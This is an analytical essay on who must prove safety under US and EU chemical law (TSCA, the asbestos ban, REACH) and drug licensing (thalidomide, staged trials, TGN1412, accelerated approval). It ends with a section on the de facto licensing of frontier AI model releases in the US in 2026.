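About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began reviewing chemicals under TSCA in 1979, and the Act let them stay there. EPA could order a company to test one of them only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities were reaching people or the environment. The agency often lacked the data to make such a finding without the tests it wanted to order. The maker of a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production but, unlike a drug company, did not have to run safety tests first.

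In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Companies also had a reason not to look for risks, because TSCA required them to report any evidence of a substantial risk that they found. Rothschild (2024), in a history of the Act, writes that most chemicals in use have never been tested for safety.

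### The asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been an easy case for EPA. The agency began work on a rule in 1979, and its expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it ordered a three-stage ban on most asbestos products. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future. That is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life.

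Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). TSCA required EPA to use the "least burdensome" restrictions that would protect people adequately, and listed the possible remedies, from warning labels to a total ban. The judges held that EPA should have started with the mildest remedy and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each. EPA had compared only two options, a total ban and no further regulation under TSCA. It had not calculated the risk under intermediate controls because it believed that no exposure was free of risk. The court answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

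The judges also reviewed the ban product by product. Brakes and similar products accounted for more than 102 of the 148 discounted lives the ban would save, at a relatively low cost per life. The court called this EPA's most impressive work and said it would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the manufacturers had disputed only the figures. But there was credible evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes might cause more road deaths in cars designed for asbestos brakes, and EPA had not studied the problem. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The ban on shingles would save about a third of a life, at $72 million to $106 million per life.

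These costs per life look so high partly because EPA counted only the lives it would save over thirteen years, up to 2000. The court noted that a twenty-year-old starting work then would still be at risk more than thirty years later. EPA treated the later lives as "unquantified benefits" and argued that they justified the cost. The judges replied that such benefits could decide a close case but could not justify costs of any size. This criticism was fair, since EPA could have counted for longer, but the demand for calculations at every step was much harder to meet. If EPA could not meet it for asbestos, with decades of evidence from sick workers, it had little hope of doing so for a chemical that nobody had studied.

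Within a week of the decision, environmentalists were calling it proof that TSCA could not control chemicals, according to a trade-press report that Nakayama (1992) cites. EPA asked the court which parts of the ban survived. Under the order in the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), EPA could still ban products that companies had already stopped making. According to Rothschild, EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the old law.

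### TSCA since 2016

Congress amended TSCA in June 2016. The American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019) describes this as the first major reform of the Act since 1976. The Council, an industry association, supported it. The new law removed the "least burdensome" requirement and requires EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. EPA considers costs only when it chooses the remedy. It can now order tests without first finding a possible risk. It must also make a decision on each new chemical before production starts, whereas previously production could start if EPA did not respond.

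Existing chemicals stay on sale while EPA reviews them, and EPA still has to prove unreasonable risk. But the reformed Act changed the other rules, and EPA has since managed to issue bans. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, almost 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos. By then, lawsuits and falling demand had removed most asbestos from American industry, though the new rule covered some remaining products, including replacement brakes. Clean Water Action's *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby* also credits the reformed Act with bans on trichloroethylene and methylene chloride, two dangerous solvents.

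Congress may weaken the law. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reported in August that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners had urged the Senate not to do so. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026). That probably makes a weaker law less likely.

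Even a duty to hand over existing information has proved hard to enforce. In October 2023 EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report on PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals" used in products such as non-stick coatings, but it has repeatedly postponed the reporting period. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt, supported by one Republican, to stop another delay (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). In late November *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026) was still setting out potential next steps.

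### REACH: no data, no market

Under REACH, a company must file a dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before it makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year. The required tests become more extensive at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage substitutes for an exposure estimate because officials can check it before anyone knows how much of the substance will reach people. It is a crude substitute, since a tonne of cleaning spray exposes more people than a tonne of a chemical that stays inside factory pipes. REACH partly accounts for this by requiring less data on chemicals that factories convert into other substances under strict controls.

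A guide from GHS Pictograms lists the reversal of the burden of proof as one of the three principles of REACH. Companies bear the full burden of producing data, but only part of the burden of persuading the authorities. Once ECHA has checked that a company's dossier is complete, the company may sell the substance. If the authorities want to restrict it later, they have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The company has to persuade them only if the substance is on the "authorisation list", a short list of especially dangerous chemicals. It must then show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

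| | TSCA, 1976 | TSCA since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces data | Companies, but only after EPA finds possible risk or large exposure | Companies, if EPA orders tests | Companies, before sale |
| Who must persuade | EPA | EPA | Authorities for restrictions, companies for authorisations |
| Strength of proof | Unreasonable risk, and no milder remedy that would work | Unreasonable risk, leaving costs aside | Unacceptable risk for restrictions; adequate control or net benefit for authorisations |
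| Default for existing chemicals | On sale | On sale | On sale once registered; off sale if on the authorisation list without a permit |

REACH has generated far more information than TSCA did. Companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations when the ten-year phase-in ended in 2018, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. They filed another 18,911 between 2021 and 2025, according to *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a summary of the European Chemicals Agency's June 2026 report by the consultancy CIRS Group. The European Commission had predicted in 2003 that REACH would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion directly over eleven years and might bring health benefits of €50 billion over thirty. The case for REACH, a law that works without risk estimates, rested partly on this very rough estimate of health benefits,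 which assumed that chemicals cause 1% of all disease and that REACH would remove a tenth of it.

Many of the dossiers are poor. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) states that ECHA demanded more information after 168 of its 183 compliance checks in 2016 (92%), and Food Packaging Forum gives 211 of 286 for 2018 (74%). These shares probably exaggerate the problem across all dossiers, because ECHA directs many checks at substances it is already concerned about. Between 2021 and 2025, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further items of information. By 2025, its checks had covered 34.5% of the substances registered above 100 tonnes a year.

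Companies can keep selling while ECHA waits for missing data, so in practice the "no data, no market" rule has often required only that they submit a dossier. In 2025 the agency received 241 replies to its demands for data and considered 70% of them sufficient, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). It asked national authorities to take enforcement action over the rest. Dossiers also go out of date. Food Packaging Forum cites a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for updating theirs.

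Some importers do not register their substances at all. Inspectors found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked a registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations* (2026) describes a surge in violations in 2024 in imports from industrial mixtures to jewellery and toys.

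Restricting chemicals remains slow. By the end of 2025, ECHA had listed 253 substances as being of "very high concern". Listing a substance triggers duties to inform customers and can lead to the authorisation list, but does not ban it. Over five years, EU governments and ECHA submitted 14 proposals for restrictions, and ECHA's committees completed 11 opinions. The authorisation system received about 230 applications, nearly 90% for chromium(VI), a carcinogen used in metal plating, and fell badly behind. The Commission has since asked ECHA to draft a restriction on chromium(VI) to replace case-by-case authorisation, which would return the burden of persuasion to the authorities.

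ECHA's June 2026 report, summarised by Certifico (2026), identifies data quality, late updates and the workload of ECHA's scientific committees as limits on the system. The Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026) adds that many substances still await full evaluation. The Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 but had not published a proposal by the end of 2025.

### How common are false alarms?

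According to a commentary from Cambridge Network, critics of European precaution regard it as a blunt instrument that kills new technologies. If they are right, the record should contain many rules against dangers that turned out not to exist. The European Environment Agency invited industry to submit examples for a 2001 report on late responses to early warnings, but no suitable ones emerged. The second volume includes Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which reports a systematic search for such cases.

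They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four works critical of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (defined as 67% or more) that the suspected danger did not exist. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, and reviewed the research themselves if neither had reported.

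| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Claim considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not appear to operate in humans, but American packets of the sweetener had to carry a cancer warning from 1977. US regulators were also slow to permit food irradiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize against a blight that did much less damage than expected. The most serious error was the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against a swine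 flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the campaign over reports of a rare nerve disease, which by then numbered 107 and included six deaths.

In 2007, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the criteria in the first version of the study allowed unproven dangers to count as "real", for instance by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and disputed statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they published the full list and are confident that genuine false alarms are few.

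They also put the burden of proof on anyone who alleges a false alarm, so the 32 unsettled cases all count against the critics, although some may turn out to be false alarms. Of another 32 cases with a firm verdict on whether the danger was real, 4 were false alarms. That share isn't an error rate for regulation, because the list is a collection of complaints and not a sample of rules. The list would also miss a harmless chemical that a company abandoned before anyone heard of it.

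The study is therefore a good reason to doubt the critics' favourite examples, but a much weaker reason to expect few errors under a stricter law. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that false alarms are rare partly because courts and cost-benefit tests make it hard for agencies to act. In the invented example above, there are 10 false alarms when the agency must prove harm and 600 when the maker must prove safety. Because the historical record comes mostly from the first kind of law, we can't use it to estimate how many false alarms the second would produce.

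### Can anyone prove that a chemical is safe?

Companies object that nobody can prove a negative. For zero risk, this is correct. Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to n animals and none develops a tumour. If the true chance of a tumour is p for each animal, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The results rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, any p large enough to make this less than 5%:

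$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A laboratory can exclude a risk above about 1 in 100 by testing 300 animals, but it would need three million to exclude a risk above 1 in a million. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

The best reply is that the law can require something a company can show. For many hazardous substances sold in quantities of 10 tonnes or more, REACH requires the company to find the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by safety factors. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a common approach is to divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The limit for the public is then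 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If the company shows that people take in at most 0.2, it has met its burden without calculating a probability.

Moving the burden of proof changes who estimates the risk and who loses if the estimate is missing, but the safety factors still contain an estimate. A factor of 100, which regulators adopted largely by convention, reflects a judgement about how wrong the animal tests could be. This method fails for carcinogens with no safe dose, so ECHA's guidance instead uses tolerable cancer risks of around 1 in 100,000 for workers and 1 in a million for the public.

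Another problem is that the company with most to gain from a favourable result commissions the tests. REACH requires laboratories to follow set methods and keep records that inspectors can audit. It also makes companies that register the same substance share data, so rivals may notice a weak study. ECHA's compliance checks suggest that these safeguards work only moderately well. But under the old TSCA, companies didn't have to produce evidence, and for most chemicals there was nothing to audit. A stronger remedy would be to revoke a company's registration by default if it misses the deadline for supplying data.

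The judges in the asbestos case raised a harder problem, that banning one substance may push manufacturers towards a worse one. They wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a toxic substitute causes it. They required EPA to consider credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous once someone had produced it, but not to test every substitute. EPA had argued that it should not delay action on a serious, well-known risk until it had quantified the risk of every replacement. Both positions have some merit, because ignoring substitutes may lead to more deaths, while waiting for full information about them keeps a known hazard in use.

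Later experience supports the judges' worry. When manufacturers removed bisphenol A from plastics and till receipts because it can interfere with hormones, many switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that turned out to have similar effects. Data requirements help if they apply equally to the old substance and its replacement, which REACH attempts and the 1976 version of TSCA did not. Regulators can also restrict a whole family of chemicals at once. Five European countries proposed this in 2023 for more than 10,000 PFAS, giving ECHA's committees their largest workload ever. The restriction would stop companies from replacing one PFAS with another, but it would also apply to any harmless PFAS unless their makers could win an exemption.

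## New drugs since 1962: permission in stages

Under REACH, companies often use animal tests to work out what dose of a chemical people can tolerate. Drug law goes further by requiring companies to test a new drug on people before selling it. Staged licensing makes this defensible by limiting the first trials to a few dozen people. The results at each stage must be good enough before the company may move on to hundreds of people, then thousands, and finally the public.

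### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1960 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors elsewhere also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. She kept asking for better data, and each request restarted the 60-day period.

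Kelsey suspected that thalidomide damaged adults' nerves. Then, in late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia reported that babies whose mothers had taken the drug were born with missing or severely shortened limbs. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 of them in the United States, where the company had sent thalidomide to 1,200 doctors without telling the agency. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that 20,000 Americans took it in this unregulated trial. FDA had kept the drug off the market but had almost no control over experiments.

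Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. They reversed the default, so that a drug stayed off the market until FDA approved it. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. They also had to obtain participants' informed consent and report serious side effects after approval.

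The requirement to prove effectiveness grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of drug prices and extravagant advertising, which began in 1959. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The requirement also matters for safety, because an ineffective drug has no benefit to justify its risks.

### From animals to the pharmacy

A company starts by giving the drug to animals, to find out which doses do harm and which organs they damage. It then asks FDA for permission to test the drug on people. The trial may start unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" within 30 days, whereas the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Letting trials start by default is reasonable as long as the first trial is small.

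The numbers of people in the table's three trial phases come from the regulation in force, *Phases of an investigation* (eCFR). The pass rates from phase 1 to FDA review come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. The rate for animal tests is a rough inference. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* states that about 4% of preclinical programmes yield a licensed drug, and Chancellor puts the success rate at 6.7% for drugs that enter phase 1, so about 60% of preclinical programmes must reach phase 1. The last rate comes from *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026), which covers 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Companies had withdrawn 42 of them by October 2025,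 for various reasons.

| Stage | People exposed | Main question | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | None | Which doses do harm, and to which organs? | About 60% |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | How does the body handle the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the common short-term side effects? | 28.0% |
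| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 55.0% |
| FDA review | Nobody new | Is the evidence good enough to allow sale? | 91.8% |
| After approval | Everyone who takes the drug, sometimes millions | Which rare or late harms appear? | 91.6% still authorised (EU) |

Multiplying the four rates from phase 1 to FDA review gives 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, so about one drug in fifteen gets from its first human trial to the market. The older figures in FDA's *Step 3* (70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25–30% for phase 3) differ a lot stage by stage but multiply to a similar total, about 6%. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) warns that industry-curated databases may give biased rates.

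Many of the other fourteen drugs fail because they don't work rather than because they are dangerous, and companies drop others because they would not sell. Chancellor reports that the phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, and thinks this is because companies now look for signs of effectiveness from the start. More recently, IQVIA (2026) found that success rates were holding steady, while development times were back at their longest in a decade.

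### How clean trials become an estimate

Before phase 1, nobody can give a defensible probability that a new drug will seriously injure the people who take it, but the trials make an estimate possible. As with animal tests of chemicals, if n patients take the drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If 3,000 patients in a trial take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the trial rules out only rates of serious reactions above 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces in the medical literature to 1975. If a drug kills 1 patient in 2,000, a trial of that size has a 22% chance of recording no deaths from it.

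The rule also shows how much each step limits the harm the next can do. These are round numbers for an imaginary drug with a clean record at every stage.

| Patients so far without a serious reaction | Highest plausible rate | People exposed in the next step | Expected serious reactions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 300 | 15 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

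Within the trials, the number of people plausibly harmed stays in the tens. Approval brings by far the largest increase in the number of people exposed, and staging protects them least at that step. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) acknowledges that some risks will become apparent only when tens of thousands or even millions of patients use a drug. Doctors' reports after approval are therefore another stage of testing, though the patients may not think of themselves as test subjects.

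Regulators still have to decide how many patients must take a drug without harm before it can be approved. For long-term drugs against conditions that do not threaten life, ICH, the body that harmonises drug rules internationally, anticipates in its guideline *Population Exposure* (1995) that about 1,500 people in total will have taken the drug. It also accepts 100 patients treated for a full year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular harm, that excludes only one-year rates above 3%. ICH does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Bouwman and colleagues complain that the guideline gives no rationale for its thresholds, and the guideline itself describes the choice of 100 as largely a judgement. The required sample size therefore still depends on an unstated view about how much risk is tolerable.

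In practice the samples are often smaller. In Bouwman and colleagues' study, the median medicine for a common disease had safety data from 1,787 people, enough to rule out an unobserved side effect with a rate above about 1 in 600. For orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, the median was 333 people, enough to rule out a rate above about 1 in 110. Across both groups the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. The FDA accepts smaller samples when a disease is life-threatening and no good treatment exists. That is sensible, but it depends on weighing likely benefits against likely harms, a kind of calculation nobody could do when the drug was new.

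A report of no harm means little if nobody looked carefully, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they watched and for how long. The rule is also of little use for illnesses that are common without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would exclude a rate above 2.4 in 1,000. But about 16 liver problems were expected among such patients even without the drug, so the study needed a comparison group that had not taken it.

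Merck withdrew another painkiller, Vioxx, in 2004, five years after its approval, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the increase, since many of their older patients would have had heart attacks without the drug.

A major advantage of trials over risk models is that nobody needs to list the possible harms in advance. Doctors record whatever happens to the patients, expected or not. Staging can therefore work even when nobody knows which harms to expect, provided that doctors would notice them.

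### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, staff at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412. The German company TeGenero hoped the antibody would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by stimulating T cells, which help direct the immune system. The dose was one five-hundredth of the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in macaque monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers calculate human doses from animal data.

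All six men soon developed a cytokine storm, in which the immune system floods the body with inflammatory signals. They needed intensive care, and some suffered permanent injury, though nobody died. Two other volunteers had received a placebo and stayed well. The staff had infused the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the antibody before anyone could see how the first would react.

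The monkeys had been a poor guide because TGN1412 acts on a receptor called CD28, which a certain type of human T cell carries and the equivalent monkey cell does not. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers had probably underestimated how much the other end of the antibody, which binds to different immune cells, contributed to the reaction. A safety factor of 500 allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, but not for the drug having a different effect in people, as it did here.

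The danger was partly visible beforehand. *TGN1412*, a review of the trial, points out that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines and the company had done too few tests on human cells. Still, no one predicted a cytokine storm at that dose, and a conventional risk assessment based on the monkey data would have rated the trial very safe.

Staging limited the damage to six people. If TeGenero had gone straight from monkeys to a trial with 300 patients, it might have injured far more. But testing the drug on one volunteer first could have limited the damage to one person, and that became the main lesson. An official inquiry under the pharmacologist Gordon Duff recommended changes, and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, issued a guideline in 2007.

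Researchers now usually treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. For high-risk drugs, they also use tests on human cells to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and start there if it is lower than the dose calculated from animal data. Suppose monkeys tolerate 5,000 milligrams, but human cells begin to respond at the concentration that 1 milligram would produce. Dividing the monkey dose by 500 gives a starting dose of 10 milligrams, while the newer method gives 1 milligram.

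Treating one person first works best for harms that affect nearly everyone. If a dose harms all who take it, the first volunteer's reaction reveals this before the other five receive it. If it harms 1 person in 10, there is a 90% chance that the first volunteer will be fine and a 53% chance that all six will be. Trials therefore have to move on to larger groups, and some people in those groups will be hurt.

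Stopping a trial also requires someone to act on the warning. In January 2016 a volunteer in Rennes, France, went to hospital after several daily doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. The trial staff gave the other five men in the group another dose the next morning, before learning how ill the first man was. He died a week later, and several of the others had neurological symptoms. The European Medicines Agency then revised its guideline, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts.

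### Drugs that arrive late or never

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and concluded that the law accounted for essentially the whole decline. He found little evidence that the drugs introduced after the law were better than those introduced before it. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug spending.

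Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without such a law. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. They found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had the same threefold fall without the amendments, then the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but explains only part of the decline.

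Peltzman also seems to have underestimated how many ineffective drugs were on sale before 1962. The amendments required FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved on safety grounds alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

Other critics of FDA focused on the years-long delay between useful drugs reaching Europeans and reaching Americans, which they called the "drug lag". William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, argued in the late 1970s that practolol, a heart drug then available in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But by then British doctors had discovered that practolol could damage patients' eyes and cause scar tissue to form in the abdomen, and its maker had largely withdrawn it. Wardell could still have been right about the drug's benefit to heart patients. Nobody knows in advance whether another month of testing will keep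 a good drug from patients or protect them from a bad one.

Officials are also more likely to hear about the harm done by a dangerous drug than the harm done by delaying a useful one. The families of thalidomide's victims knew what had caused the injuries. A patient who dies because a drug is still in trials usually has no idea that it would have helped, so an agency that responds to complaints will tend to be too slow to approve drugs.

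### Accelerated approval

In 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, FDA introduced accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. A company can sell a drug once it improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or feel better.

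Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, modelled how much this early access extended the lives of patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that FDA had approved in this way between 2012 and 2020, combining survival figures from the trials with insurance claims.

The estimated gain was 76,164 years of life among about 179,000 patients, or roughly five months each. Medicare patients would have lost those years if FDA had insisted on full evidence first, which supports the critics of delay. But three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received them for uses that later lost approval. The additional cost to Medicare was $20.1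 billion. Each year of life gained cost about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

The weak point of accelerated approval is that the default changes once the drug is on sale. If the confirmatory trial is late, the drug stays on the market, much as untested chemicals did under TSCA. The company has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Naci and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of the uses approved between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. In more than half of cases, FDA accepted another surrogate measure as confirmation.

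Removing a drug could also take years. In 2011, FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a large trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until April 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal.

Congress reformed the system in December 2022. FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the old withdrawal procedure as lengthy and unduly constrained, and the new one as faster and more transparent, with a shorter timetable for appeals. FDA's December 2024 guidance sets out the details.

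In 2020, FDA granted accelerated approval to Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. It withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026, after doctors had used the drug in this way for six years. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival. Zepzelca remains on sale for another use, in combination with a second drug.

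*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many other studies FDA ordered as a condition of approval, including safety studies and studies of medical devices, are behind schedule or overdue. In principle, the EU puts more pressure on companies, because its conditional approvals last only one year and companies must apply to renew them.

### When staging works

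Staging depends on harm showing up at a small scale. Most drug reactions do, because one patient's reaction doesn't depend on how many other people take the drug. Antibiotic resistance is an exception. A trial with 3,000 patients may show that an antibiotic is safe and effective, but it cannot show how quickly bacteria will adapt once millions of people take the drug. Releasing an AI model to a few users first has the same limitation if the harm comes from millions of copies interacting.

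The harm must also appear soon enough to influence the next decision. From about 1940 to 1971, doctors gave millions of pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, many of them by then in their teens or early twenties. Even a delay of weeks can be too long. In a 1993 trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug that had seemed safe in several animal species, five patients died and two needed liver transplants. Some of these patients became seriously ill only after they had stopped taking the drug.

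Trial participants have to resemble the people who will later use the drug. Suppose that 2% of future users have a kidney disease that gives them a 1 in 10 chance of a fatal reaction, and that the trial excludes them. The trial could then follow 3,000 patients without a death and appear to rule out death rates above 1 in 1,000, even though the drug will kill 1 in 500 users. Similarly, drug trials usually exclude pregnant women, so even the stages that Congress required after 1962 might have missed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Regulators now rely on tests in pregnant animals to fill that gap, but thalidomide has much weaker effects in rats and mice than in people.

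Finally, somebody must be able to stop the exposure. Economists say waiting for evidence has "option value" because it keeps this choice open. With an ordinary pill, FDA can halt a trial or revoke an approval, and the drug leaves patients' bodies within days or weeks, though it may already have injured them. With a gene therapy that permanently alters a patient's cells, FDA can only prevent new treatments. It recommends that companies monitor patients for up to 15 years after some of these therapies. Monitoring may reveal late harm, but it cannot remove the altered genes.

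## Frontier model releases in the US in 2026: improvised licensing and the bills that would replace it

In June 2026 the US government began to control when American companies could release their most powerful AI models. The process was a little like drug licensing, because officials saw a model first, a small group of customers used it next, and the public had to wait. Congress spent decades writing and amending drug law, but it has passed no law on how officials should judge an AI model. By early December its members had proposed three bills to address this, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had circulated its own draft.

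### From a voluntary framework to controls on release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at hacking alarmed the government. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which led to a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models. The order stated that it did not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

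Ten days later the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. The controls took both models offline. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners in the US, so they are awkward to apply to an online service with users everywhere. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this use unprecedented.

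OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a new model ready two weeks later. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan "at the request of the US government". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

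Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

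The White House denies that it approves releases. It can cite the disclaimer in the order, and no published rule requires a company to wait for an official's agreement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replies that the system is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a rival's models offline. The critics have the stronger argument, because a company that delays a launch when officials ask, and goes ahead once they agree, is seeking permission even if the system is called voluntary.

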